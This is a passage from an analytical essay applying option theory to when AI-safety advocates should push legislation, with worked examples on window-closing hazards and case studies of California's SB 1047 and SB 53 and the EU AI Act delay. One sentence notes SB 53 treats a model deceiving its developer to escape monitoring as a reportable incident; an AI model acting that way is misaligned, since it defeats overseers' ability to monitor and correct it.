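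McDonald and Siegel acknowledge that they leave out one important case, in which an opportunity expires on a known date. Under a constant hazard, the required ratio of benefits to costs stays the same until the window closes. With a fixed date, the ratio falls as the date approaches, and on the last day any project whose benefits exceed its costs is worth doing. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, makes the same point about a patent or mineral lease that is about to expire: the less time a firm has left to delay, the less irreversibility should affect its decision. A legislative session is more like the lease than like a window with a constant hazard.

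The model also assumes that the firm owns its opportunity. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies option theory to companies adopting AI, repeats a warning by Adner and Levinthal that a series of decisions is a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss, and a real decision still to make. A patent holder has a right to act later, but an organization hoping for an AI law depends on legislators to take up its bill, and the harm that accumulates while it waits may have no limit.

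New opportunities can also appear. Nishihara suggests this may explain idle farmland in Japan, where owners may leave fields uncultivated because a zoning change could one day let them build houses. For plausible inputs, the prospect of a second use raised the value of the owner's option by almost 50%. The prospect of a better bill likewise makes waiting more valuable, so an organization that considers only how its current opportunity could vanish will act too soon.

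### Lead time and the spread of closing dates

In McDonald and Siegel's model, a firm completes its project as soon as it decides to invest, but a campaign for a law has a lead time. All of that lead time counts against the time available if the window closes because a technology spreads, but only the part before the law is adopted counts if the window closes for political reasons.

In a simple example, an audit requirement would take two years and a licensing system for AI developers would take four. If everyone knows the window will close in exactly three years, only the audit campaign will finish in time. If the window is instead equally likely to close at any moment in the next six years, the average closing date is still three years away, but the audit campaign has a 67% chance of finishing in time and the licensing campaign has a 33% chance.

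| Belief about the closing date (average of three years) | Two-year campaign finishes in time | Four-year campaign finishes in time |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly year 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Any time from year 1 to year 5 | 75% | 25% |
| Any time from now to year 6 | 67% | 33% |
| Constant hazard | 51% | 26% |

Spreading out the possible closing dates adds early closings, which can interrupt a short campaign, and late ones, which can give a long campaign time to finish. In the first three rows, the four-year campaign's chance rises by as much as the two-year campaign's falls. Under a constant hazard, a few windows last for decades, so 63% have to close before year 3 to keep the average at three years. Both campaigns therefore have a lower chance than under an even spread over six years. A constant hazard helps only longer campaigns. A seven-year campaign has a 10% chance under a constant hazard, but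 none if the window is sure to close within six years.

An organization that plans around the average date therefore makes two errors. It treats the audit campaign as safe, although the campaign would fail under a third of the possible closing dates. It also rules out the licensing campaign, which would be the better bet if licensing were worth more than twice as much as audits. Claude Henry warned against replacing an uncertain outcome with its average, and his warning applies to dates as well as benefits.

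The spread of possible closing dates also determines how much a better forecast would be worth. Suppose audits are worth 100 points and take two years to pass, licensing is worth 180 and takes four, and the organization can campaign for only one. If the window is equally likely to close at any time in the next six years, audits are the better choice, worth 67 points on average against 60 for licensing. If the organization could learn the exact closing date before choosing, it would pick licensing when the window lasted more than four years and audits when it lasted between two and four, for an average of 93 points. Knowing the date is therefore worth up to 27 points. If the window were certain to close in year 3, further research on the date would be worth nothing.

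A wider spread of possible closing dates can give a four-year campaign a chance it didn't have before, but doubts about whether licensing would work are still a reason to hold back. In *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, Majd and Pindyck (1987) find that greater uncertainty about a project's value discourages investment even more strongly when the project takes time to complete, because the later stages are contingent.

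The organization also doesn't have to commit its whole budget to a long campaign at the start. If the window is equally likely to close at any time in six years, there is a one-in-three chance that it will close within the first two. The organization would then have to abandon the licensing campaign, but it could keep the money it had set aside for the rest. If the window is still open after two years, the campaign has a 50% chance of finishing in time. The organization should weigh that chance against the cost of the campaign's last two years and ignore what it has already spent.

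### What a year of delay costs

Forecasters often summarize their views with a median, the date an event is equally likely to come before or after, and people who use published AI timelines tend to quote the medians. The median doesn't show how much a delay would reduce the chance of success. An organization that starts a two-year campaign now needs the window to stay open for two years. If it starts a year from now, it needs the window to stay open for three. Waiting makes a difference only if the window closes during that third year.

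Each belief in the next table has a median closing date of three years from now. A campaign that starts a year late finishes in year 3, so it has a 50% chance of success under every belief. But how much the delay reduces that chance varies by a factor of ten.

| Belief about the closing date | Success if the campaign starts now | Success if it starts in a year | Loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
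| Between year 2½ and year 3½ | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| Any time from now to year 6 | 67% | 50% | 17 points |
| Constant hazard of 0.23 | 63% | 50% | 13 points |
| 45% within a year, 10% between year 2½ and year 3½, 45% after year 6 | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

(These are percentage points of success, not points on the scale used for the audit rule.)

To use such figures in the decision about the audit rule, let S(t) be the chance that the window is still open after t years, and T the lead time. Acting now is worth 46 × S(T), and waiting a year is worth 70 × S(T + 1). The closing probability that belongs in the original formula is therefore

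q = [S(T) − S(T + 1)] / S(T),

the share of the windows lasting long enough for an immediate campaign that would close before a delayed one could finish. From the top of the table to the bottom, q is 50%, 25%, 21% and 9%. Only the first of these exceeds the break-even value of 34%, so an organization with a two-year campaign should start now if it holds the first belief, and wait if it holds any of the others.

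If the campaign takes only one year, the conclusion for the top row reverses. The window is certain to be open in both year 1 and year 2, so the organization can wait a year without risk of missing it and should use that year to study the rule. Lead time is irrelevant to the comparison only when the hazard is constant, because an open window is then equally likely to close in any year. The original example could leave out lead time for this reason.

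The bottom row describes a window with a 45% chance of closing within a year. Starting a two-year campaign now rather than later doesn't reduce that risk, because the campaign can't finish within the year. The risk is a reason to look for a measure that could pass within a few months. It may even be a reason to wait, because an organization that can afford only one serious campaign could see whether the window stays open through the first year before spending its money.

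The September 2026 warnings about the congressional window were useful to anyone with a finished bill, but an organization that had not started drafting would have missed the session with or without them. That organization needed to know how long the new Congress would stay interested, and whether that would be enough time for its bill.

### What a quiet year reveals

Nobody knows the closing hazard itself. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1 per year, in which case windows last ten years on average, or 0.9 per year, in which case they last a little over one. The average hazard is 0.5, but the window is more likely to stay open than one with a known hazard of 0.5. Its chance of lasting two years is 82% at the lower hazard and 17% at the higher, or 49% overall, compared with 37% at a known 0.5.

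Each year that the window stays open gives an organization in this position more evidence for the slow case. The window has a 90% chance of lasting a year in the slow case and a 41% chance in the fast one, so if it lasts a year, the probability of the slow case rises from 50% to 69%. The expected hazard for the following year falls to 0.69 × 0.1 + 0.31 × 0.9, or about 0.35.

| Years the window has stayed open | Probability of the slow case | Expected hazard | Chance of lasting this long | Chance at a known hazard of 0.5 |
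|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 69% | 0.35 | 66% | 61% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.23 | 49% | 37% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.11 | 31% | 8% |

Economists have found this pattern in valuing the distant future. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) asks how to value a project's effects centuries from now, such as slower climate change, when nobody knows what interest rate will apply. He shows that the correct method is to calculate what a future dollar is worth today at each possible rate and average those values, rather than average the rates. Over a long period, compound interest makes the high-rate scenarios add almost nothing to the average, so the effective rate falls toward the lowest possible one. The British and French governments have adopted discount rates that decline over time, according to Freeman, Groom and Pizer.

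The same mathematics applies when the uncertain rate is a closing hazard instead of an interest rate. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) notes that Weitzman's uncertain rate can stand for an unknown but constant hazard. His formula also shows that the expected hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of the possible hazards, with each weighted by its probability given that the window is still open. For the two hazards here, the variance is 0.16 at first, so the expected hazard initially falls at about 0.16 a year. If people agreed closely about the hazard, the variance would be small, and they would learn very little from the window staying open another year.

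Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, applies the idea to rewards that might never arrive. A known, constant hazard leads to the same discount rate at every delay. People in experiments instead discount as if the hazard were lower at longer delays, which makes sense if they are unsure what it is. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) reproduces Sozou's curves for several sets of beliefs about the hazard with the same average, and the curves differ, so the average alone doesn't determine how quickly the discount rate falls.

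An organization may prefer to consider a range of hazards instead of two. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives a rule for a range described by the gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative. In one version, the expected hazard starts at 0.5 and falls to 1/(2 + t) after t quiet years, so it is 0.33 after one year and 0.14 after five. The organization reasons as if it had already watched similar windows for a total of two years and seen one close, and it adds each quiet year to that total.

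These updates can change the decision about the audit rule. At a known hazard of 0.5, the chance of the window closing in the first year is 39%, so the organization should act. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, that chance is 34.4%, almost exactly the break-even value. If the organization waits and the window survives, the chance of closing in the second year is only 25%. It might then decide to wait again and could go on postponing for years. But a second year of waiting is worthwhile only if the organization learns about as much as in the first, and further study usually has diminishing returns.

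The argument assumes that the hazard is unknown but constant, so it misleads when a fixed deadline is approaching. If a window is equally likely to close at any time in the next six years, the hazard is 0.17 now, 0.25 after two years and 1 after five, because each year the window stays open leaves less time in which it can close. The hazard also rises in Tannira and Bettencourt's model of retirement, where the yearly risk of death goes from less than 0.1% at age 30 to about 0.7% at 65, and surviving to 65 gives a person no reason to expect that risk to start falling.

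A window's survival can be evidence that it has a deadline. Suppose an organization thinks the window is equally likely to close exactly two years from now or to have a constant hazard of 0.5 per year. The chance that it closes within the first year is 20%. A window with the two-year deadline is certain to survive that year, while one with the constant hazard has only a 61% chance. If the window is still open after a year, the probability of the deadline therefore rises to 62%, and the chance that the window closes by the end of the second year is 77%. An organization that had left the deadline out of its calculations would have concluded instead that the window had become less likely to close soon.

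Before estimating how long an AI policy window will last, it helps to separate the things that could close it. A scandal that pushes AI out of the news, or the departure of an important committee chair, could happen at almost any time, and a long run without such an event is some evidence that they are rare. Elections and the end of a congressional term have fixed dates, so lasting until then isn't evidence of lasting longer. The Republican majorities in Congress lasted through every week of November 2026, but that didn't make them any more likely to last beyond January. Technical causes tend to become more likely over time. If open models keep catching up, a law that depends on controlling a few laboratories becomes more likely to lose its purpose each year.

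### When the need for a rule affects how long the window stays open

The running example also assumes that the closing date is unrelated to whether the rule is good. But the organization will drop a bad rule anyway, so it loses nothing if the window closes when the rule is bad. The relevant probability is therefore the chance that the window closes given that the rule is good.

If the overall probability of closing is 30%, waiting is worth 70 × 0.7, or 49 points, which is 3 more than acting now. But suppose the probability is 40% if the rule is good and about 7% if it is bad, which still gives 30% overall. Waiting is then worth only 70 × 0.6, or 42 points, and the organization should act now.

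| Chance of closing if the rule is good | Chance of closing if the rule is bad | Overall chance | Value of waiting | Value of acting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 30% | 56 | 46 |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 49 | 46 |
| 40% | 7% | 30% | 42 | 46 |

Models that treat a closing hazard as extra discounting leave out any link between the window's closing and the value of acting. McDonald and Siegel assume that the sudden loss of the opportunity is uncorrelated with ordinary changes in the project's value, and Nishihara assumes the same about his disappearing projects. Weitzman assumes that the uncertain return on an investment is unrelated to the state of the world, and notes that dropping this assumption complicates the mathematics. For an AI rule, the hazard added to the discount rate should be the hazard of the window closing if the rule is good.

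This hazard is plausibly higher than average, because outside audits are most useful if models are quickly becoming dangerous, and fast progress could also close the window. Capable models would spread beyond the few companies the law covers, and the covered companies would have more money to oppose it. If progress is slow, the law may do little good, but the window stays open because the technology has changed little and fewer interests have formed around it. An organization that believes this should treat an average forecast of the closing date as too optimistic for its purposes. That holds even if it gives every scenario equal attention and has not yet considered whether its leverage, the difference its effort makes, is greater in some of them.

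Accidents can reverse the correlation. If the dangers are real, some may cause incidents that frighten the public and bring legislators back to the subject, as OpenAI's cyber incident did in July 2026. In that case, the window is more likely to stay open in the worlds where the rule is needed, as in the top row of the table, and waiting is worth 56 points.

The advantage of waiting depends on visible accidents happening before any disaster that can't be undone, and soon enough for legislators to respond. People also have to blame AI for them. A cyberattack that investigators trace to a particular model could meet these conditions, but a gradual loss of jobs might never produce an event that opens a window, and an engineered pandemic could open one too late. The harm from the accident also counts against waiting. If waiting for it reduces the value of a good rule by more than about 18 points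 out of 100, the advantage disappears even when the chance of the window closing is only 20%.

AI can be dangerous even if a particular rule would do nothing to make it safer. If a proposed rule requires audits that miss the real dangers, accidents will still happen. Those accidents would keep the window open for a measure that doesn't work, and might lead a frightened legislature to pass it. An organization that counts on accidents to keep the window open has to ask whether they are more likely when its own rule would help, and not only whether they are more likely when AI is dangerous.

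To estimate the right probability, the organization can imagine that the year has passed and the study has shown that the tests work, then ask how likely it is that the window has already closed. It can ask the same question about a study showing that the tests fail. If the two answers are the same, the overall forecast is good enough.

When the chance of closing depends on whether the rule is good, a window that is still open is evidence about the rule. Suppose again that the chance of closing is 40% if the rule is good and 7% if it is bad, and that the window is still open a year later. Even if the organization has learned nothing else, its confidence in the rule should fall from 70% to 60%, because windows stay open more often when the rule isn't needed. If accidents keep windows open and the probabilities are 20% and 53%, the same observation should raise its confidence to 80%, giving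 it more reason to push for the bill.

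## Windows that partly close and windows that reopen

An organization that waits until a window has closed can usually still get something, although every calculation so far has assumed it gets nothing. In September 2024 the governor of California vetoed a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and exactly a year later he signed a weaker one. How much an organization loses by missing a window depends on what it can still get afterward, and how soon.

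### What is left after a window closes

A window can partly close in several ways. Legislators may still be willing to pass the audit rule, but only in a weaker form that lets companies test their own models. They may apply it to fewer companies, or leave it to one state when Congress could have applied it to all fifty. Supporters may have to give up something else in return for the rule, or it may take effect later.

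How much value each of these removes depends on the case. If five companies train every dangerous model, a rule that exempts everyone else loses almost nothing. A rule in one large state can change what companies do elsewhere if they find it easier to follow the same procedures everywhere, but not if they can avoid the rule by moving. If a rule is worth 100 points, political losses of 20 points leave 80% of its value, and losses above 100 leave nothing because the organization would refuse to accept them. Starting 16 months late loses about 13% of the benefit if the harm would otherwise fall evenly over ten years, and nearly all of it if the harm comes all at once during the first year.

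The residual share, k, is the fraction of an intervention's value that an organization can still obtain after the window has closed. If the organization with the audit rule waits a year and learns whether the rule is good, its plan is worth 70 points if the window stays open and 70k if it closes. On average, waiting is worth

70(1 − q + qk).

Acting now is still worth 46 points, so the break-even closing probability is

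q* = 0.343 / (1 − k),

where 0.343 is 24/70, the break-even value when a closed window leaves nothing.

| Residual share | Value of waiting if the window has a 50% chance of closing | Break-even closing probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 34% |
| 0.25 | 44 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 56 | 86% |
| 0.66 or more | 58 or more | None, because waiting is always better |

An organization that expects an even chance of the window closing, and assumes that closing would wipe out all the value, will act now because acting is worth 46 points and waiting is worth 35. If half the value would in fact survive, waiting is worth 52.5 points and the organization has acted too soon. If the share that survives is above about 0.66, it should wait even if the window is certain to close, because it loses less than 24 points when the window closes and gains 24 by finding out whether the rule is bad.

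This assumes that a year's delay does no harm and that the study settles the question. When the delay lost 10 points and the study caught only half of bad rules, the break-even probability was just under 10%. If a weaker rule has proportionally smaller benefits and harms, dividing by 1 − k still works, but in that case a residual share of 0.5 raises the break-even only to about 20%. Waiting would be right for every value of q only if k were above 0.9.

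Looking at partial losses one at a time can also make a situation seem less urgent than it is. Suppose that while the organization studies its rule, opponents win three concessions, each of which leaves 85% of the value that remained. No single concession would justify acting early in the original example, since 0.85 is well above 0.66. But waiting is worth 59.5 points after one concession, about 51 after two, and only 43 after three, which is less than acting now. An organization that compares each loss only with the value left after the previous one will not notice that it should already have acted.

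Even multiplying the losses can be too optimistic, because the parts of a rule often depend on each other. Audits do little good if nobody can penalize a company that fails one, and incident reports do little good if no agency has the staff to read them. So losing the penalties could reduce the rule's value by more than the penalties' own share of it.

### How likely a second chance is

A closed window may reopen, or the chance to act may disappear for good, for instance because models that the rule was meant to control have spread. The reopening rate, μ, is the rate per year at which a closed window opens again. The final closing hazard, ν, is the rate per year at which the chance disappears permanently. If both are constant, the chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−(μ+ν)t). Multiplying this by μ and adding up over all future dates gives the chance that the window reopens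 first:

k = μ / (μ + ν).

With a reopening rate of 0.3 per year and a final closing hazard of 0.2 per year, k is 0.6 and q* is 86%. The window takes two years on average to either reopen or close for good. A reopened window may offer only a weaker rule. If that rule yields 70% of the original value, k falls to 0.42 and q* to 59%.

The formula gives a window that reopens in fifteen years as much weight as one that reopens next spring. If the rule loses value at 10% a year while the window is closed, adding that rate to μ and ν in the denominator lowers k from 0.6 to 0.5. If the rule would be useless unless the window reopened within two years, k is 0.38 and q* is 55%. Two organizations can therefore agree about the politics but disagree about k because one has shorter AI timelines.

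As with the chance of closing, the rates that matter are those that apply if the rule is good. Rapid AI progress could raise both rates, because it makes accidents more likely and spreads the technology faster.

### What missing a vote has cost

AI legislation has very little history from which to estimate these rates, but US ballot measures have a long one. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff followed more than 800 state policies that had been put to close referendums since 1900. A measure that gets 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that gets 49.5%, so if one is in force decades later and the other isn't, the vote is a likely reason. Researchers call this comparison of cases just above and just below a cutoff a regression discontinuity design.

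According to Zach Freitas-Groff of Stanford IRiSS, policies that narrowly passed were 40 percentage points more likely to be in force than those that narrowly failed, and the gap was about as large 100 years after the vote as after 20 or 40. After 100 years, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers. Many losing measures did pass later, but mostly within the first few years or decades.

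Dividing the second share by the first suggests a residual share of about 0.5, which would put q* for the audit rule at 69%. But this calculation counts a policy adopted sixty years late as a full recovery. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) covers a period closer to the one that matters for AI. It uses the same kind of comparison on 1,640 local votes about paying to preserve open land, held in 1,031 US municipalities between 1988 and 2012.

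Within five years, municipalities that had narrowly lost a vote held an average of 0.47 more votes than those that had narrowly won, and passed 0.28 more. Gill and colleagues infer that nearly half of the losing municipalities tried again and more than a quarter succeeded. Those shares are approximate because the winning municipalities sometimes held further votes. On average, the losing municipalities never caught up in total funding.

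A residual share of 0.28 gives a break-even probability of 48%, or less if the later measures are smaller. The reopening rate of 0.3 and final closing hazard of 0.2 imply a 55% chance of a second opening within five years, about twice the success rate of these municipalities. An organization that used those rates for its own policy would need a reason to expect more success than the municipalities had.

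Why defeats last also matters. The explanation that best fitted Freitas-Groff's data was that interest in a subject fades after the vote, so supporters of a losing measure move on and nobody proposes it again. He found little sign that policies had built their own support or changed people's minds. Political scientists often explain lasting policies by path dependence, in which each step makes it harder to change direction. One of them, Paul Pierson, described how policy feedback can cause this, as when a new program creates its own defenders. If path dependence were the main reason defeats last, an organization that missed its window would face stronger opposition every year.

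On that account, an organization that keeps a proposal alive can expect a higher residual share than one that gives up. Freitas-Groff estimates that winning a vote raises the long-run chance of having the policy by about 60 percentage points if nobody would have tried again after a loss, and by about 40 if supporters were free to try again. The estimate assumes that a second or third win would have the same effect as the first.

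Ballot measures are an imperfect guide to AI law because voters accept or reject a fixed text, while legislators can bargain over one. Freitas-Groff's smaller sample of bills in Congress suggests that failed bills often pass later in a weaker form, so an AI bill may be more likely to pass in some form, but what passes may be worth less. A decision to preserve farmland is also still worth making ten years late, but a rule about who may have the most capable models might not be, so the final closing hazard could be higher for AI.

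Attention to AI is also rising, whereas interest in most ballot measures falls after the vote. Freitas-Groff found somewhat weaker persistence for policies likely to attract more interest later. If the same holds for AI, both defeats and victories would be easier to reverse. Both studies also begin with a proposal that reached a vote and almost won. An organization that spends the year studying its rule has no draft that legislators have debated and no list of members who voted for it, so its second chance may be worse than that of a campaign that narrowly lost.

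### California's second attempt

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first California bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and expense, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and said this could give the public a false sense of security. The same day, he announced that experts would advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

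Wiener returned the next year with SB 53. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The Senate approved the final version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The table compares the vetoed bill (AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*) with the enacted law (the California Legislature's *SB 53*, 2025).

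| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Developers write one before training and publish it with redactions | Large developers publish one with redactions |
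| Dangerous models | Duty of reasonable care, and no release if the risk of severe harm is unreasonable | Large developers have to follow their own published plans |
| Shutdown | Developers have to be able to shut down every copy they control | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement, but large developers disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
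| Data centers | Operators identify customers who use enough computing power to train a covered model | No requirement |
| Oversight | A new nine-member board approves regulations | No new board, and the state's emergency office receives reports |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
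| Public computing cluster | Planned, if the state funds it | Planned, if the state funds it |

SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's disclosure requirements but dropped most of its outside control. The duty of care survives only in the introductory findings, where the legislature observes that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation that caused harm would have been about $10 million for the cheapest model covered. BillTrack50 puts the limit under SB 53 at $1 million.

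Some provisions that appear in both SB 1047 and SB 53 are narrower in SB 53. Under SB 1047, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counted as an incident if it increased the risk of severe harm. Under SB 53, it counts only if someone is killed or injured. A company whose most capable model was stolen could therefore have nothing to report until someone was hurt, unless the theft met another part of the definition.

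SB 53 also added a requirement that large developers send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. It counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring as an incident if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. To create a single state standard, it also bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how these developers manage such risks.

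The delay itself meant losing less than a full year of the strictest provisions, and most of the loss came from SB 53's weaker requirements. SB 1047's annual audits and its penalties for violations that caused harm would have begun in January 2026. SB 53 took effect that same month, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

The size of the residual share depends on what someone wanted from the first bill. The organization in the running example wants compulsory outside audits, which SB 53 does not contain. If the organization values what remains at a tenth of the original, q* is 38%, barely higher than if it had lost everything. Someone who mainly wanted published safety plans and incident reports might put k at 0.8, and by the original formula should have been content to wait. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's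 SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. If they copy it, k rises, though a federal law that displaced state rules could lower k again.

California's experience is weak evidence that waiting is safe. The window reopened within a year, but Senator Wiener, the governor and a supportive legislature were all still there. More importantly, Wiener hadn't waited. He had already gotten SB 1047 through the legislature, and the governor vetoed it but asked experts for advice. The second attempt, SB 53, succeeded, and in it the legislature cited the recommendations of a state working group. That attempt might not have happened without SB 1047.

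It is also unclear how much more legislators knew when they wrote the second law. Newsom had criticized the first bill's focus on the largest models, yet SB 53 uses the same threshold for computing power and applies its main duties to fewer companies. Legislators seem to have learned more during the year about what the governor would sign than about which rules would make AI safer. If the same were true of the audit rule, waiting a year would raise the chance of passing a bill, but r, the chance that a year of study exposes a bad rule, would be low.

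### Losing ground after a rule has passed

An organization that gets its rule adopted can still lose part of it later. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties begin in stages. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. Makers of regulated products that contain AI, such as medical devices, had until August 2027.

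In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the timetable in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have started. They moved the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They also added bans from December 2026 on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so the law's supporters gained something from reopening it too.

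Freitas-Groff's method would miss most of this, because it records whether a policy is in force, and the AI Act has been in force throughout. A 16-month delay matters little to someone who expects automated hiring to cause the same harm every year for decades, but a great deal to someone who expects most of the damage before 2028.

The running example has so far assumed that a good rule, once adopted, delivers its full 100 points. Suppose instead that later amendments remove a fifth of a good rule's benefit, whether the organization wins it this year or next. If they also remove a fifth of a bad rule's harm, the values of acting now and waiting both fall by a fifth. The break-even closing probability, q*, then stays at 34%, again assuming that waiting is worth nothing if the window closes. If companies weaken good rules while bad ones stay as they are, acting now is worth 56 − 24 = 32 points,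 and q* rises to 43%. If legislators are good at correcting mistakes and remove three-quarters of a bad rule's harm, acting now is worth 56 − 6 = 50 points, and q* falls to 11%.

Supporters of the Omnibus can argue that it corrected a mistake, because companies would have spent money on duties that nobody had yet explained how to meet. Critics can argue that companies used the missing standards to put off rules they disliked. The delay is consistent with both accounts. If the standards are finished and the duties begin in December 2027, the supporters will have the better case. A second postponement would strengthen the critics' case.

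## How to estimate when a window will close

Every closing probability so far has been an assumption, but an organization with a real bill has to estimate its own. A single guess at how much time is left mixes together causes that behave differently. It is easier to estimate each cause separately, using the political calendar for elections and sessions, past cases for public attention, and AI forecasts for technical change.

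The estimate also needs an event that would settle whether the window has closed. Anyone can check a forecast that no committee will have voted on an audit requirement by the end of 2027, unlike a forecast that Congress will lose interest in AI.

### Dates on the calendar

The Congress that convenes in January 2027 will end in January 2029, and any bill it hasn't passed by then dies. The president's term ends the same month. These dates are as close to certain as anything in the forecast, but they are only the latest a bill could pass. A bill may also be introduced when little of the term is left. Two House sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models, on 23 July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Their Congress had less than six months left, part of which would be taken up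 by an election campaign.

State legislative sessions are shorter but more frequent. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew an AI safety bill in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it in the next session. Utah's legislature holds a 45-day general session each year, so Fiefia knows when his window will close and roughly when it will reopen.

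A federal law could also set the date when the states' window closes. Fiefia objects to a proposal that would close it for three years from the day the law took effect by displacing state AI laws. In November 2026 Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, proposed that the bill displace only state laws weaker than its own rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes this as a floor. A floor would leave the window open for stricter state rules.

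Having time left on the calendar doesn't guarantee that legislators can pass a law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists more than a dozen AI proposals that members may pursue from January, but the firm considers the timing of any law uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White House.

### How long attention lasts

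The best-known account of fading interest is *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the American economist Anthony Downs. He argued that public concern about most domestic problems rises and falls in five stages, largely regardless of whether the problem gets better or worse. At first only specialists worry. Then an event alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem until they learn what a solution would cost. Interest declines, and the problem is then neglected for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest. Downs wrote that the length of the stages varies from issue to issue, so his theory predicts that interest will decline but not when.

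After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quoted the political scientist Danny Hayes, who applied this cycle to news coverage of gun control. He argued that journalists would move on unless new events kept them interested, and that the public would then lose interest too. Four months after the shooting, the Senate voted down wider background checks. Congress passed its next major gun law in June 2022, a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas.

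However, news coverage is an imperfect guide to what legislators are doing. Hogwood (1985) compared US opinion polls with the activity of federal organizations and found that activity peaked at the same time as public concern or in the period just after. An organization that counts headlines may therefore think a window has closed while government is still working on the issue.

Howlett, who found cycles in what the Canadian parliament discussed, also tested what preceded those discussions. Media coverage clearly rose before parliamentary mentions on only one of his six issues, capital punishment, where it led by about two months. Mentions of the six issues together peaked in the months before and just after elections. Mentions of all six also rose around the speech from the throne, in which the government announces its program, but these correlations were weak. These findings don't measure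 how long a legislature stays willing to pass a law.

The time between a shock and the law that followed it is closer to what an organization needs.

| Event | Federal law | Time from event to signing |
|---|---|---|
| Uvalde shooting, May 2022 | Bipartisan Safer Communities Act | 1 month |
| Terrorist attacks, September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | 6 weeks |
| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes–Oxley Act | 8 months |
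| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, September 2008 | Dodd–Frank Act | 22 months |

Congress took between one month and almost two years to act in these cases, but all of them are successes, and a list of shocks that led to nothing would be much longer. The time Congress took is also only a lower limit on how long it would have stayed willing to act. A second scandal also helped Sarbanes–Oxley, when WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud about a month before the signing.

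*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) looked beyond successes by comparing US states that had a mass shooting with states that had none, over 25 years. In the year after a shooting, legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills. The number of new laws loosening gun restrictions rose by 75% where Republicans controlled the legislature, but there was no clear effect on the laws passed where Democrats did. The extra attention after a shooting sometimes led to the opposite of the policy gun-control advocates wanted.

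Congress had not passed an AI safety law by early December 2026, nearly five months after OpenAI disclosed its cyber incident. In three of the five cases in the table, Congress took longer than that, so the delay is only weak evidence that the window has closed. In mid-September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but said the process might still be slow.

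New incidents can prolong attention. Suppose interest fades six months after each incident, and incidents arrive at random, twice a year on average. The chance that no new incident occurs in the six months after the last one is then 37%. With four incidents a year, it falls to 14%. If AI incidents are becoming more common, attention is therefore likely to last longer than it does after a typical scandal.

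### From a capability date to a policy deadline

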